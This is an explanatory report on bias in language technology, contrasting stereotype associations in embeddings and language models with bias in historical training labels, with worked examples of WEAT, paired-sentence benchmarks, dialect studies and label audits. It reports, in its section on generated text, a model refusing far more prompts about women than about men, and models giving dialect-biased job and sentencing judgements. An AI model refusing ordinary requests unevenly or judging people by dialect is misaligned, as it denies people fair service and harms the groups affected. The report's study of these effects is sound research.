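# Stereotype associations and biased historical labels as sources of bias in language technology: how to find each and what reduces it

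## Two ways a language system comes to treat groups differently

Language technology, or software that processes text, is biased when it systematically treats people differently by sex, race, age or other social group for no reason related to the task. Employers use language technology to screen job applications, universities use it to rank candidates, and internet platforms use it to find abusive posts. Researchers have traced much of this bias to two sources. Stereotype associations are links between a group and a trait that a system learns from patterns in ordinary text. Historical label bias arises when a system learns from past human decisions that were unfair to a group. A system can have both, and a method that removes one may not affect the other.

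### Classifiers, embeddings and language models

A text classifier assigns each text a label from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", or "interview" or "reject". *Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2025) describes the goal as learning a function that maps texts to labels. A ranking system is similar but outputs a score. The program learns from example texts, each supplied with an answer called a training label. It adjusts its internal numbers until its own answers are as close as possible to those labels.

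In hiring, the observed label is usually the decision the firm made at the time. The true label is the judgement a fair and accurate assessor would have given, which is rarely available. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that "success" in a job is ambiguous, and that a firm sees it only in the people it hired. Developers therefore train on past decisions as a stand-in for the true label.

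Software cannot calculate with words directly, so it first turns them into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a document, and embeddings with similar meanings lie close together. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "sweet", which is closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "soup". The numbers are based on which words appear near each other in text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

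A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. A large language model does this with a neural network of billions of adjustable numbers, trained on an enormous body of text. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model repeatedly exposed to sentences like "The professor said that he" might come to associate professors only with male pronouns. The model would learn this association from the text alone, without anyone having made a decision about an actual professor.

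An employer who wants to rank applications can therefore train a classifier on labelled data, which was the standard method until about 2019, or use the newer method of prompting a large language model, that is, typing in an instruction such as "score this CV for an engineering post". A prompted model has not been trained on the firm's past decisions, so it cannot learn the firm's past unfairness from them, though it can still learn associations from its training text. Human judgements also influence these models, because developers train them on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. An employer who pastes a few old decisions into the prompt as examples brings back some of the old labels, although Jurafsky and Martin think such examples mainly convey the task and the format of the answer. Many systems are hybrids,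 in which a language model supplies the embeddings and a small classifier learns from past decisions, so both stereotype associations and biased labels can affect them.

### One ranking system, two sources

Suppose an engineering firm has ten years of applications on file, each marked "interview" or "reject", and wants software to rank the next batch. Sex is a protected attribute here, a characteristic that should not decide the outcome. The firm deletes the box for sex, but the applications still contain group signals, which are anything that lets a reader or program infer the attribute, such as a first name, a pronoun in a reference letter, or captaincy of a women's football team.

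A stereotype association is a link that a model has learned between a social group and a trait, role or sentiment. In the firm's system, the application that mentions the women's team might get an embedding slightly further from "engineer" than an otherwise identical application that mentions a men's team. The model had already learned this link when the firm bought the software.

Historical label bias is a systematic gap, which differs by group, between recorded decisions and the quality they should have captured. Suppose a system learns from ten years of decisions by a firm's managers, who held women to a higher standard than men for most of that time. Good applications from women will then be marked "reject" more often than equally good ones from men. A manager who makes mistakes equally often on everyone's applications adds noise to the labels but no group gap. Better learning does not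 remove label bias, because a system that imitates the managers perfectly also reproduces their bias.

The two sources can be present or absent independently, which gives four cases.

| | Neutral representation | Stereotyped representation |
|---|---|---|
| Fair labels | The ranking follows qualifications. Groups differ where their qualifications differ, unless some other source of bias is at work. | Equally qualified women can rank lower because their embeddings lie further from "engineer". Fair labels may correct part of this during training. |
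| Biased labels | The system learns the managers' penalty and applies it wherever an application reveals sex. | The system can apply both penalties. Removing the association leaves the managers' penalty in place. |

"Neutral" in the table means free of links between groups and traits. A neutral representation may still reveal who is a woman. Without that information, the system could not apply the managers' penalty specifically to women.

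Isley and colleagues put this into a formula. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. Then they spoiled the labels on purpose, adding *b* points on average to each man's score and subtracting *b* on average from each woman's. To measure the resulting bias they compared predictions on counterfactual pairs, two versions of one application that differ only in group signals. When the error in the labels depends on nothing but group, the average gap in predicted score between the male and the female version is

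gap = baseline gap + 2*b* × *d*

The baseline gap is the gap in a model trained on the true scores. *d* is the change in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man when the application switches from its female to its male version. It is close to zero if the applicant's sex is hard to infer from the embedding and close to one if it is easy to infer. For the commercial text embeddings in the study, *d* was 0.91, so almost all of the injected bias passed through. Stereotype associations contribute to the baseline term and label bias to the other term, so reducing one does not necessarily change the other.

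The baseline was −0.64 points (± 0.56), a small advantage for the female versions, even though the labels were correct by construction. Isley and colleagues suspect that the embeddings missed something relevant to admission that correlates with gender, so gender cues served as a proxy for it; models with richer information about past performance showed almost no gap. Adding this baseline to the effect of label bias gives a total gap of about 1.2 points in men's favour at *b* = 1, but the two effects cancel at *b* = 0.35. A test that measured only the total gap would then find nothing, even though both biases are present.

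Amazon's internal tool for screening CVs shows how hard the sources of bias are to tell apart from outside. Citing a 2018 Reuters report, Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023) recount in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP through the Lens of the Jim Code* that the tool favoured men over women with the same skills and qualifications. It marked down CVs with terms like "women's". The usual explanation is that past hiring at Amazon favoured men and the tool copied this pattern. Isley and colleagues offer another explanation, that a representation that left out job-relevant features correlated with gender could produce the same penalty even with fair labels. The reported behaviour fits both explanations, which call for different fixes.

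### Where the distinction comes from

The separation of labels from representations goes back to Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*. They had noticed that researchers kept proposing fixes for biased results without saying where the bias arose, and that a method for one kind of bias often had no effect on another. Their typology has four points where bias can enter. The first, label bias, is somewhat broader than historical label bias because it also covers hired annotators who lack expertise or hold prejudices.

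Selection bias arises when the people who produced the training data differ from the people the system will be used on. For instance, software for parsing grammar long worked best on the prose of middle-aged white men, because developers had trained it on the Wall Street Journal. Overamplification occurs when a model exaggerates a difference in its training data, perhaps an acceptable one, in its predictions. In one set of image captions, 58% of those involving a person in a kitchen mentioned women, but standard models trained on that set predicted a woman 63% of the time. Semantic bias is the presence of unwanted associations and stereotypes in the embeddings, and corresponds closely to what this report calls stereotype association.

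Selection bias and overamplification are the "other sources" that can affect even the top-left cell of the table. Shah and colleagues add that the sources compound, and that label and selection bias in particular can be hard to separate. For example, the engineering firm's file might contain unfair decisions and also very few women.

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (Bansal, 2022) repeats this typology unchanged. Elsafoury and Abercrombie also use it, adding a fifth source that Hovy and Prabhumoye proposed in 2021: research design, which is tilted towards English. They argue, however, that all the technical sources descend from racism, sexism and homophobia in society, and that only work on those will fix the problem. That is plausible as history, but it gives little help to an employer who must decide this year whether to rework the labels or the embeddings.

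### Words with several meanings

The term "bias" is often poorly defined, and it can cover both stereotype associations and the effects of biased labels. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias and found that their motives were often vague and inconsistent, with little explanation of which behaviour harms whom, or why. It lists three findings that had all been treated as self-evident "racial bias": embeddings that place African American names nearer to unpleasant words, sentiment programs that score a sentence differently when the name in it changes, and toxicity detectors that rate tweets with features of African American English as more offensive. The first is a stereotype association. The third comes partly from the labels because, as Shah and colleagues note, annotators had not allowed for the writers' background and linguistic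 norms. Five years later, *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Talat and Blodgett, 2025) still found definitions under-specified, inconsistent or lacking justification.

"Implicit" and "explicit" are confusing in a subtler way, because researchers use them in several senses. In psychology, explicit bias is conscious and people can report it, while implicit bias is unconscious and researchers infer it from reaction times. Some work on language models keeps close to this sense. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises experiments by Bai and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 largely refused to agree with stereotyped statements but showed bias on indirect tests. Other work uses the words to describe how the input indicates a person's group. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) calls bias explicit when the prompt states the group and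 implicit when the model responds to an indirect signal such as a name. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) start from the psychological definitions but test implicit bias in the input sense, replacing the word "Muslim" in their prompts with "a person who prays five times a day". People who work with training data sometimes also use "explicit" for bias in recorded decisions.

From here on, "explicit" and "implicit" describe only how group membership reaches the system. Group membership is explicit when the text states it and implicit when a group signal suggests it. The terms do not refer to attitudes or to whether the bias came from text or from labels.

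*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses "historical bias" for past unfairness that has affected people's actual skills, and "measurement bias" for errors in how existing skills are recorded. If schools steer girls away from programming, fewer women will apply with programming experience, and a fair assessor would record that. Historical label bias, despite its name, is a form of measurement bias, as when a woman who can program is marked "reject" in the file.

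### Measuring the difference, and who bears it

Two quantities describe unequal outcomes. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system selects. The group error gap is the difference between groups in an error rate, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the system rejects.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the engineering firm, and 40 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified. The system shortlists 40 of each, so both selection rates are 40% and the ranking looks fair. But the shortlist includes 36 of the 40 qualified men and only 39 of the 60 qualified women. The system has therefore rejected 10% of qualified men and 35% of qualified women, a group error gap of 25 percentage points. If it instead rejected 10% of the qualified applicants in each group and shortlisted nobody else, it would close that gap but select 36 men and 54 women, so the selection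 rates would no longer be equal. Bansal uses the standard terms demographic parity for equal selection rates and equality of opportunity for equal treatment of qualified applicants.

Measuring the error gap requires the true labels. Suppose the firm's managers had judged the men correctly but, among the women, had recorded only those 39 as good candidates. Measured against the managers' records, the system would have missed no good women, and the same shortlist would show a 10-point gap against men. Comparing selection rates does not require labels, but it does require some view of what the right rates would be, and Shah and colleagues concede that people may struggle to agree on one.

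Neither number captures every kind of harm. Blodgett and colleagues separate allocational harm, where a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly, from representational harm, where it portrays a group unfavourably, demeans it or ignores its existence. A writing assistant that calls every engineer "he" does representational harm even if no one loses a job. The firm's ranking does allocational harm, possibly without producing any offensive text. Label bias in hiring leads directly to allocational harm, while stereotype associations lead to it less directly. The *Embeddings* chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook describes how a search for programmers might rank documents with women's names lower, but the research of the time seldom checked whether this happened. Of the 146 papers in the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, and four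 proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

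## Measuring stereotype associations in a model

### How patterns in text become associations

A model can pick up stereotype associations from text alone because software computes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, from which words appear near each other. In word2vec, a common method, every word starts with a random list. The program works through billions of words of text and predicts each word from its neighbours. After each prediction, it shifts the numbers slightly so that a word's list fits those of its actual neighbours better and those of randomly chosen words worse. Words with similar neighbours receive similar shifts, so their lists end up close together even if the words never appear in the same sentence.

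Suppose the sentences around "engineer" often contain "he" and "his", while those around "nurse" more often contain "she" and "her". Training then shifts the vector for "engineer" in many of the same ways as the vectors for other words common in sentences about men, including "he". After enough text, the vector for "engineer" is closer to the one for "he" than to the one for "she".

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) showed how closely this geometry follows the social world in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Their earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), gives the numbers in detail. They took existing embeddings, trained with another method, GloVe, on 840 billion words of web text, and computed how much nearer each of 50 occupation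 words lay to female words than to male ones. This difference correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics.

Some associations accurately describe who does which job, but they can still do harm in a ranking system. The share of women among engineers is no evidence of whether a particular woman applying for an engineering job can do the work.

### The Word Embedding Association Test, step by step

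The 2017 article also introduced the standard measure of such links, the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It is based on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words with two keys as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when "flower" and "pleasant" share a key than when "insect" and "pleasant" do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of association. WEAT uses the closeness of embeddings instead of reaction times.

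The tester first chooses two target sets of words, *X* and *Y*, whose associations they want to compare, and two attribute sets, *A* and *B*, which define the contrast. Sets work better than single words because most words have several meanings, which makes any one comparison noisy. For example, *X* could hold "engineer", "mechanic" and "programmer", *Y* "teacher", "nurse" and "receptionist", *A* "he" and "man", and *B* "she" and "woman".

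WEAT next measures how similar each target word is to each attribute word. It uses cosine similarity, which depends on the directions in which two embeddings point. The cosine is found by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the lengths of both lists. For the short lists (4, 3) and (1, 0), the products add up to 4 and the lengths are 5 and 1, so the cosine is 0.8. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.

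The association score of a word *w* is its average similarity to one attribute set minus its average similarity to the other:

*s*(*w*) = mean cosine with *A* − mean cosine with *B*

If "engineer" has cosines of 0.56 with "he" and 0.48 with "man", its male average is 0.52. If it has cosines of 0.20 with "she" and 0.24 with "woman", its female average is 0.22. Its score is then 0.52 − 0.22 = +0.30. The invented numbers for all six words are as follows.

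| Word | Set | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | *X* | 0.52 | 0.22 | +0.30 |
| mechanic | *X* | 0.41 | 0.21 | +0.20 |
| programmer | *X* | 0.33 | 0.29 | +0.04 |
| teacher | *Y* | 0.35 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| nurse | *Y* | 0.24 | 0.44 | −0.20 |
| receptionist | *Y* | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.14 |

The effect size expresses how far apart the two target sets are, relative to the spread of all the scores:

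effect size = (mean score in *X* − mean score in *Y*) ÷ standard deviation of the scores in *X* and *Y* together

Here the means are 0.18 and −0.08, the difference is 0.26, and the standard deviation is 0.176, so the effect size is about 1.48, out of a maximum of 2.

Finally, a permutation test checks whether a random grouping of the same words could easily have produced as large a difference. There are 20 ways to split six words into two sets of three. The tester computes the difference between the sets for every split and counts how many exceed the real one. Only the split that swaps "programmer" and "teacher" does, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With eight words per set, there are 12,870 splits, so the test can give much stronger evidence. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that this step matters because a large effect size can be an accident of how the embeddings are spread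 out.

The p-value concerns words, not how many people hold a stereotype. The effect size does not show how strong the association is in absolute terms, because it would still be 1.48 if every score in the table were ten times smaller. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and advises treating the results with caution.

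### What the original tests found

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took their word sets from earlier psychological studies, which kept them from picking words to suit the result. They dropped a few names that were too rare in the web text. These are some of their effect sizes for the GloVe embeddings.

| First target set, with the attribute it lay nearer to | Second target set, with the opposite attribute | Effect size |
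|---|---|---|
| Flowers, pleasant words | Insects, unpleasant words | 1.50 |
| European American names, pleasant words | African American names, unpleasant words | 1.41 |
| Male names, career words | Female names, family words | 1.81 |
| Mathematics words, male words | Arts words, female words | 1.06 |
| Science words, male words | Arts words, female words | 1.24 |

The flowers and insects served as a check on the method, since hardly anyone disputes that association. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated every test on word2vec embeddings of Google News and again found large, statistically significant effects. The gender scores of occupations in the two sets of embeddings correlated at 0.88.

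One of their tests used names from a famous field experiment on hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements, changing only the names, and found that applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embeddings, the European American names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names were, with an effect size of 1.50. The draft assumes that closeness to pleasant words can stand in for an invitation to interview, but the test involved no employer or screening system.

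### Sentence probabilities and paired sentences

WEAT suits embeddings that give each word one fixed list of numbers, but in later language models the list changes with the surrounding sentence. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes an adaptation by Kurita and colleagues that places the target and attribute words in sentence templates before measuring their association.

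Another approach uses the model's probabilities directly. Some language models learn by filling in hidden words, so a tester can give such a model the sentence "___ is an engineer" and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she". Suppose they are 0.60 and 0.20, a ratio of 3. The model may give "he" a higher probability in any sentence, so the tester also hides the occupation and compares the same two probabilities again. If they are now 0.50 and 0.25, the ratio is 2. Dividing 3 by 2 gives 1.5, the factor by which "engineer" increases the preference for "he".

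Paired-sentence sets extend the idea to hundreds of stereotypes. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such set, CrowS-Pairs, which crowdworkers wrote. Each item has two nearly identical sentences, such as "The Black man was aggressive" and "The White man was aggressive", and the tester checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. The usual score is the percentage of items on which the stereotyped version gets the higher probability, and 50% counts as unbiased. StereoSet, another widely used set, includes items that keep the group fixed and vary the trait.

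Both sets have drawn heavy criticism, above all in *Stereotyping Norwegian salmon* (2021), an inventory by Blodgett and others of pitfalls in such benchmarks. The underlying problem is that the builders of these sets seldom say clearly what a stereotype is or how a good model should behave. *Power(ful) Associations* (Devinney, 2025) examines a StereoSet item that offers two ways to complete "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". The set labels "soft" as the stereotype and "determined" as its opposite. But calling girls determined can imply that they need determination because they lack boys' natural ability. "Soft" is also mainly a stereotype of white and East Asian women, while Black women are commonly stereotyped as strong or angry. A preference for "determined" therefore does not show that a model is free of stereotypes.

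Another, simpler fault in the item is that "soft" and "determined" differ in how common they are and how naturally they fit the sentence. Either difference can change the probabilities even if the model associates neither word with girls.

Faulty items can hide bias as well as create the appearance of it. If a model prefers the stereotyped version in 60% of all items, but 40% of the items are meaningless and the model splits evenly on those, its rate on the valid items is about 67%. Zhang and colleagues warn that crowdsourced items vary in quality and that the writers' own backgrounds can influence them, so a tester needs to read the items before trusting the overall rate.

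### Indirect tests for current language models

Developers now train chat models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, so direct questions reveal little about the models' stereotype associations. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested GPT-4 on existing benchmarks. On 98% of the questions that gave too little information to choose between two people, it correctly answered that it could not tell. They then designed two indirect tests that need only a model's written answers, so outsiders can test the many models whose owners do not give them access to the embeddings.

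The first is a word association test. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words, two group words such as "boy" and "girl", and an instruction to write one of the group words after each listed word. The score is the sum of the proportions of words that the model paired in line with the stereotype, minus 1. A score of 1 means complete agreement with the stereotype, 0 means no bias and −1 means the complete reverse. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities words and "boy" after five of seven science words, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

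The second is a decision test designed to match the first. The model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each one of two tasks. For example, after inventing a married couple called Julia and Ben, it must choose who leads a workshop on weddings and who leads one on management. Any single answer either fits the stereotype or reverses it, so only the average over many runs is informative. An unbiased model should give the stereotypical answer in 50% of runs on average.

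Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 different prompts on eight models, among them GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 2, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Averaged over the models, the word test and the decision test each showed a bias on 19 of the 21, although the decision biases were weaker. On sexual orientation, the models favoured the marginalised group, gay people, in both tests. Larger models tended to have higher association scores. GPT-4 tended to recommend applicants with African, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for clerical work and those with Caucasian names for supervisory work.

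The size of these effects depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Bai and colleagues removed the comparison and asked GPT-4 a yes-or-no question about one person, its answers were much less biased. It agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, and 100% of the time that she should study humanities.

The choice of group words also affects the result. In the paper's most extreme example, a run with GPT-4, the model assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. Both words are also colours with old figurative meanings, as in "a black mood". Tests that used African names found smaller effects, so part of this association may have little to do with race.

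### Newer models, with and without reasoning

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models from four companies and still found associations. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias, with 50 runs for each. They also compared ordinary answers with answers that the model gives after writing out intermediate steps, which developers call reasoning.

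| Model family | Mean score, ordinary answers | Mean score, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1; o3 for reasoning) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

All four model families showed clear stereotype associations without reasoning. With reasoning, the scores of GPT and Claude fell by more than two thirds, while those of Gemini and Llama changed little. The comparison is most direct for Claude and Gemini, because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. For GPT, the scores with and without reasoning come from different models, and for Llama, reasoning meant only that the prompt included an instruction to think step by step.

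A second experiment looked at neutral words that take on good or bad associations from the words around them. "Cause", for example, often appears near "damage", and "restore" near "peace". The models had these associations too, and reasoning did not significantly reduce them in any model family. That is evidence against the idea that reasoning weakens learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones think it more likely that reasoning brings answers into line with the values developers train into a model, which cover race and gender but not words like "cause". They also accept that a reasoning model might do well on this task and still be biased in the same way elsewhere. If so, a low bias score on a recognisable test of prejudice is weak evidence about how the model will treat a CV.

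### Judgements from dialect alone

All the tests so far use group words or names. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used only dialect to signal the group. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probabilities of adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word. If "lazy" has a higher probability after the African American English version, the model associates it with that dialect. They also used a second set of unpaired tweets, because people who write in different dialects tend to write about different things.

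Across 12 model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives most strongly associated with African American English were less favourable than those Americans chose for African Americans in surveys from the 1930s. When the prompt named African Americans explicitly, the models mostly produced positive adjectives. Texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard spelling cannot explain it.

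When the researchers then asked the models to make decisions about speakers, the models matched speakers of African American English less with jobs such as professor or economist and more with jobs such as cook or guard. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death sentence in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. No court works like this, so the results show that the association can affect a model's decisions but give little indication of how large the effect would be in practice.

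Training on human feedback did not remove the dialect effect. When African Americans were named explicitly, the favourability of the adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which did not have this training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) confirm the dialect effect in newer models. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate every tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English tweets worse, and the gap grew when both tweets in a pair appeared side by side. This increase was not consistent across other Llama versions, but it agrees with what Bai and colleagues found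 about comparisons, and it matters for hiring, where software ranks applicants against each other.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found favourable answers when they named the group. The two results may be compatible, because the prompts differed. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as people, a question that safety training prepares a model for, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet with the name of a dialect and asked the model to rate the tweet.

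Dialect also shows that an association in a finished chat model need not come from co-occurrence alone. Hofmann and colleagues point to web text that parodies African American English, and note that developers filter out open racism but have no comparable check for prejudice about dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* adds that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training sets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training, often prefer standard English. Reward models learn from preference data, so part of the dialect effect may start in human ratings, which would make that part closer to label bias. A test that looks only at the finished model's answers cannot separate the effect of the training text from that of the ratings.

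### Why the scores disagree

Different measures of association often give different results for the same model. Delobelle and colleagues reported this for English in 2022, and later work supports it. When Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's word test scores with WEAT-style scores from OpenAI's separate embedding models, the correlation was only 0.36 for individual prompts. Averaging over all the prompts for each stereotype raised it to 0.72. The two measures therefore agree fairly well on which stereotypes are strong, but the score from a single prompt is weak evidence of a stereotype's strength.

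The measures disagree partly because they capture different things. *DEBIE* (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) collects several of them in one piece of software. One, WEAT, compares how near male and female words lie to, say, career words. Another checks whether a program can separate the male words from the female words, regardless of careers. An embedding can do well on the first test and badly on the second, because it can reveal a person's sex without linking it to any job.

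Measures of generated text agree even less. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) collected 450,000 completions of prompts like "Women can" and "Men can" from 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They measured the agreement between a sexism detector and a toxic-language detector with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa was 0.09 for GPT-2, 0.16 for GPT-3 and practically zero for GPT-4 and GPT-5. It tends to be low when one detector flags almost nothing, so the drop is probably due in part to the newer models' cleaner language.

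The same study offers more concrete evidence that toxicity scores miss differences between groups. GPT-5 mentioned breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none of the 10,000 about women, and the detectors rated the completions about men as harmless. GPT-5 refused 11.5% of the prompts about women and 0.6% of those about men, which may explain some of the gap.

The choice of word lists and prompt wording can also affect the result. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced the short lists of pleasant and unpleasant words with much larger ones from a psychological dictionary. European American names still scored as more pleasant than African American names, but the study found no clear difference in sentiment between male and female names. Small changes to a prompt can shift a model's probabilities unpredictably, so Hofmann and colleagues used several prompts for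 every measurement. A tester who uses only one list and one template cannot know whether another choice would have reversed the result.

A test also detects only the biases its designer thought to look for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who never thinks of caste and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. It proposes a program that searches an embedding for groups of names and the words unusually close to them, without a predefined list. Research on bias also has large gaps in coverage. Of 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, 151 dealt with gender, 57 with race or ethnicity and 25 with nationality.

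Even a well-made association score does not measure bias in decisions. Suppose the engineering firm runs WEAT on the embeddings it has bought and gets 1.48 for technical jobs. The classifier it trains on them may rely on that association heavily, or hardly at all if the applications contain better evidence of skill. The firm can learn whether a lower score would lead to fairer shortlists only by examining the shortlists. Because WEAT tests only the embeddings, the firm would get 1.48 whether its managers' past decisions had been fair or had penalised women for ten years.

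## Auditing past decisions before training on them

To learn whether an employer's past decisions were fair, an auditor has to examine the labels, preferably before anyone trains a model on them. The employer's records contain the observed labels but usually not the true ones, so an audit needs outside evidence about what the right decisions would have been.

### How a recorded label can go wrong

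*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines labels as biased when the probability that an observed label matches the true label differs between groups. It describes three ways this can happen.

A construct gap arises when the file records something other than the quality of interest, and it can exist even when every record is correct. One widely used American algorithm was meant to find patients who would benefit from extra care, but it used past health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had often cost less than equally ill white patients because they had less access to care, so the algorithm ranked healthier white patients above sicker Black ones.

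Label measurement bias arises when labels record the right quantity but with larger errors for one group. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained on the oximeter readings would learn those errors.

Human labelling bias arises when the people who assign the labels disfavour a group, as the engineering firm's managers did. In an experiment that Li and colleagues cite, people who scored higher on a sexism scale were less likely to notice and report gender bias in image search results.

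These causes often overlap. A firm that uses promotions to measure ability has a construct gap, because promotion and ability are different things, and it also relies on the judgement of the managers who decided the promotions. Separating the causes is still useful, because better training for managers would not fix a badly chosen proxy.

### Error rates by group

Overall agreement between observed and true labels can hide bias. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are qualified, and assessors wrongly reject a fifth of the qualified women and wrongly accept a fifth of the unqualified men. The labels are then 90% correct for both groups, although every error either hurts a woman or helps a man. An auditor therefore needs two rates for each group, where 1 means "accept" or "qualified" and 0 means "reject" or "unqualified":

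wrongful rejection rate = P(observed 0 | true 1, group)

wrongful acceptance rate = P(observed 1 | true 0, group)

The vertical bar means "given", so the first line is the probability that a qualified member of the group has "reject" on file.

Consider 10,000 past applicants, 3,000 from a minority and 7,000 from the majority, with half of each group qualified. The assessors made these errors.

| | Minority | Majority |
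|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Qualified | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Qualified but rejected | 600 (40% of the qualified) | 175 (5%) |
| Unqualified but accepted | 75 (5% of the unqualified) | 700 (20%) |
| Accepted in total | 975 (32.5% of applicants) | 4,025 (57.5%) |

The two groups are equally qualified, but their acceptance rates in the file differ by 25 points. The assessors contributed to this gap both by rejecting good minority applicants more often than good majority ones and by accepting weak majority applicants more often than weak minority ones.

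### Why a test on the same labels misleads

Developers usually test a model on past cases that they held back from training. The same assessors labeled those cases, so a model scores higher if it repeats their mistakes. The next table compares a model that copies the assessors' decisions exactly with an ideal model that accepts every qualified applicant and nobody else.

| | Copies the assessors | Always right |
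|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the observed labels | 100% | 84.5% |
| Applicants with "accept" on file whom the model rejects | 0% of minority, 0% of majority | 7.7% of minority, 17.4% of majority |
| Truly qualified applicants whom the model rejects | 40% of minority, 5% of majority | 0% of minority, 0% of majority |

On the firm's own test, the copying model makes no errors and shows no error gap between groups, even though it accepts 60% of qualified minority applicants and 95% of qualified majority ones. The ideal model looks less accurate and appears biased against the majority by almost 10 points, because it rejects the 700 unqualified majority applicants whom the assessors had accepted. A developer relying on these results would therefore choose the copying model over the ideal one.

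Li and colleagues found the same reversals in experiments with US census data from 1994, in which about a third of the men and a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000. To simulate a fairer measure of what people deserved to earn, they changed the labels of randomly chosen women from "low" to "high" until the two rates matched, and treated the result as the truth. They then trained models on the original labels, starting with ten people and adding up to 200 more, one at a time. They tried five methods of choosing whose label to add next, three of which were designed to improve fairness.

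With one of the fairness methods, the model appeared more accurate for women than for men when measured against the observed labels, and the gap appeared to shrink as the data grew. Measured against the simulated truth, the model was less accurate for women and the gap was widening. The other four methods showed a similar pattern. The method that looked fairest on the observed labels was the least fair when measured against the simulated truth.

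A second experiment used 1,471 real tweets, each labelled by about ten crowdworkers as offensive or not. For each tweet, Li and colleagues kept only the label from the worker with the largest bias against African American English. As the training set grew, the accuracy gap between dialects again appeared to close, but it widened when measured against a more careful set of labels. Both experiments show that this reversal can happen, but they are too artificial to show how often it does. The first simulated its ground truth, and the second used the most biased labeller for each tweet.

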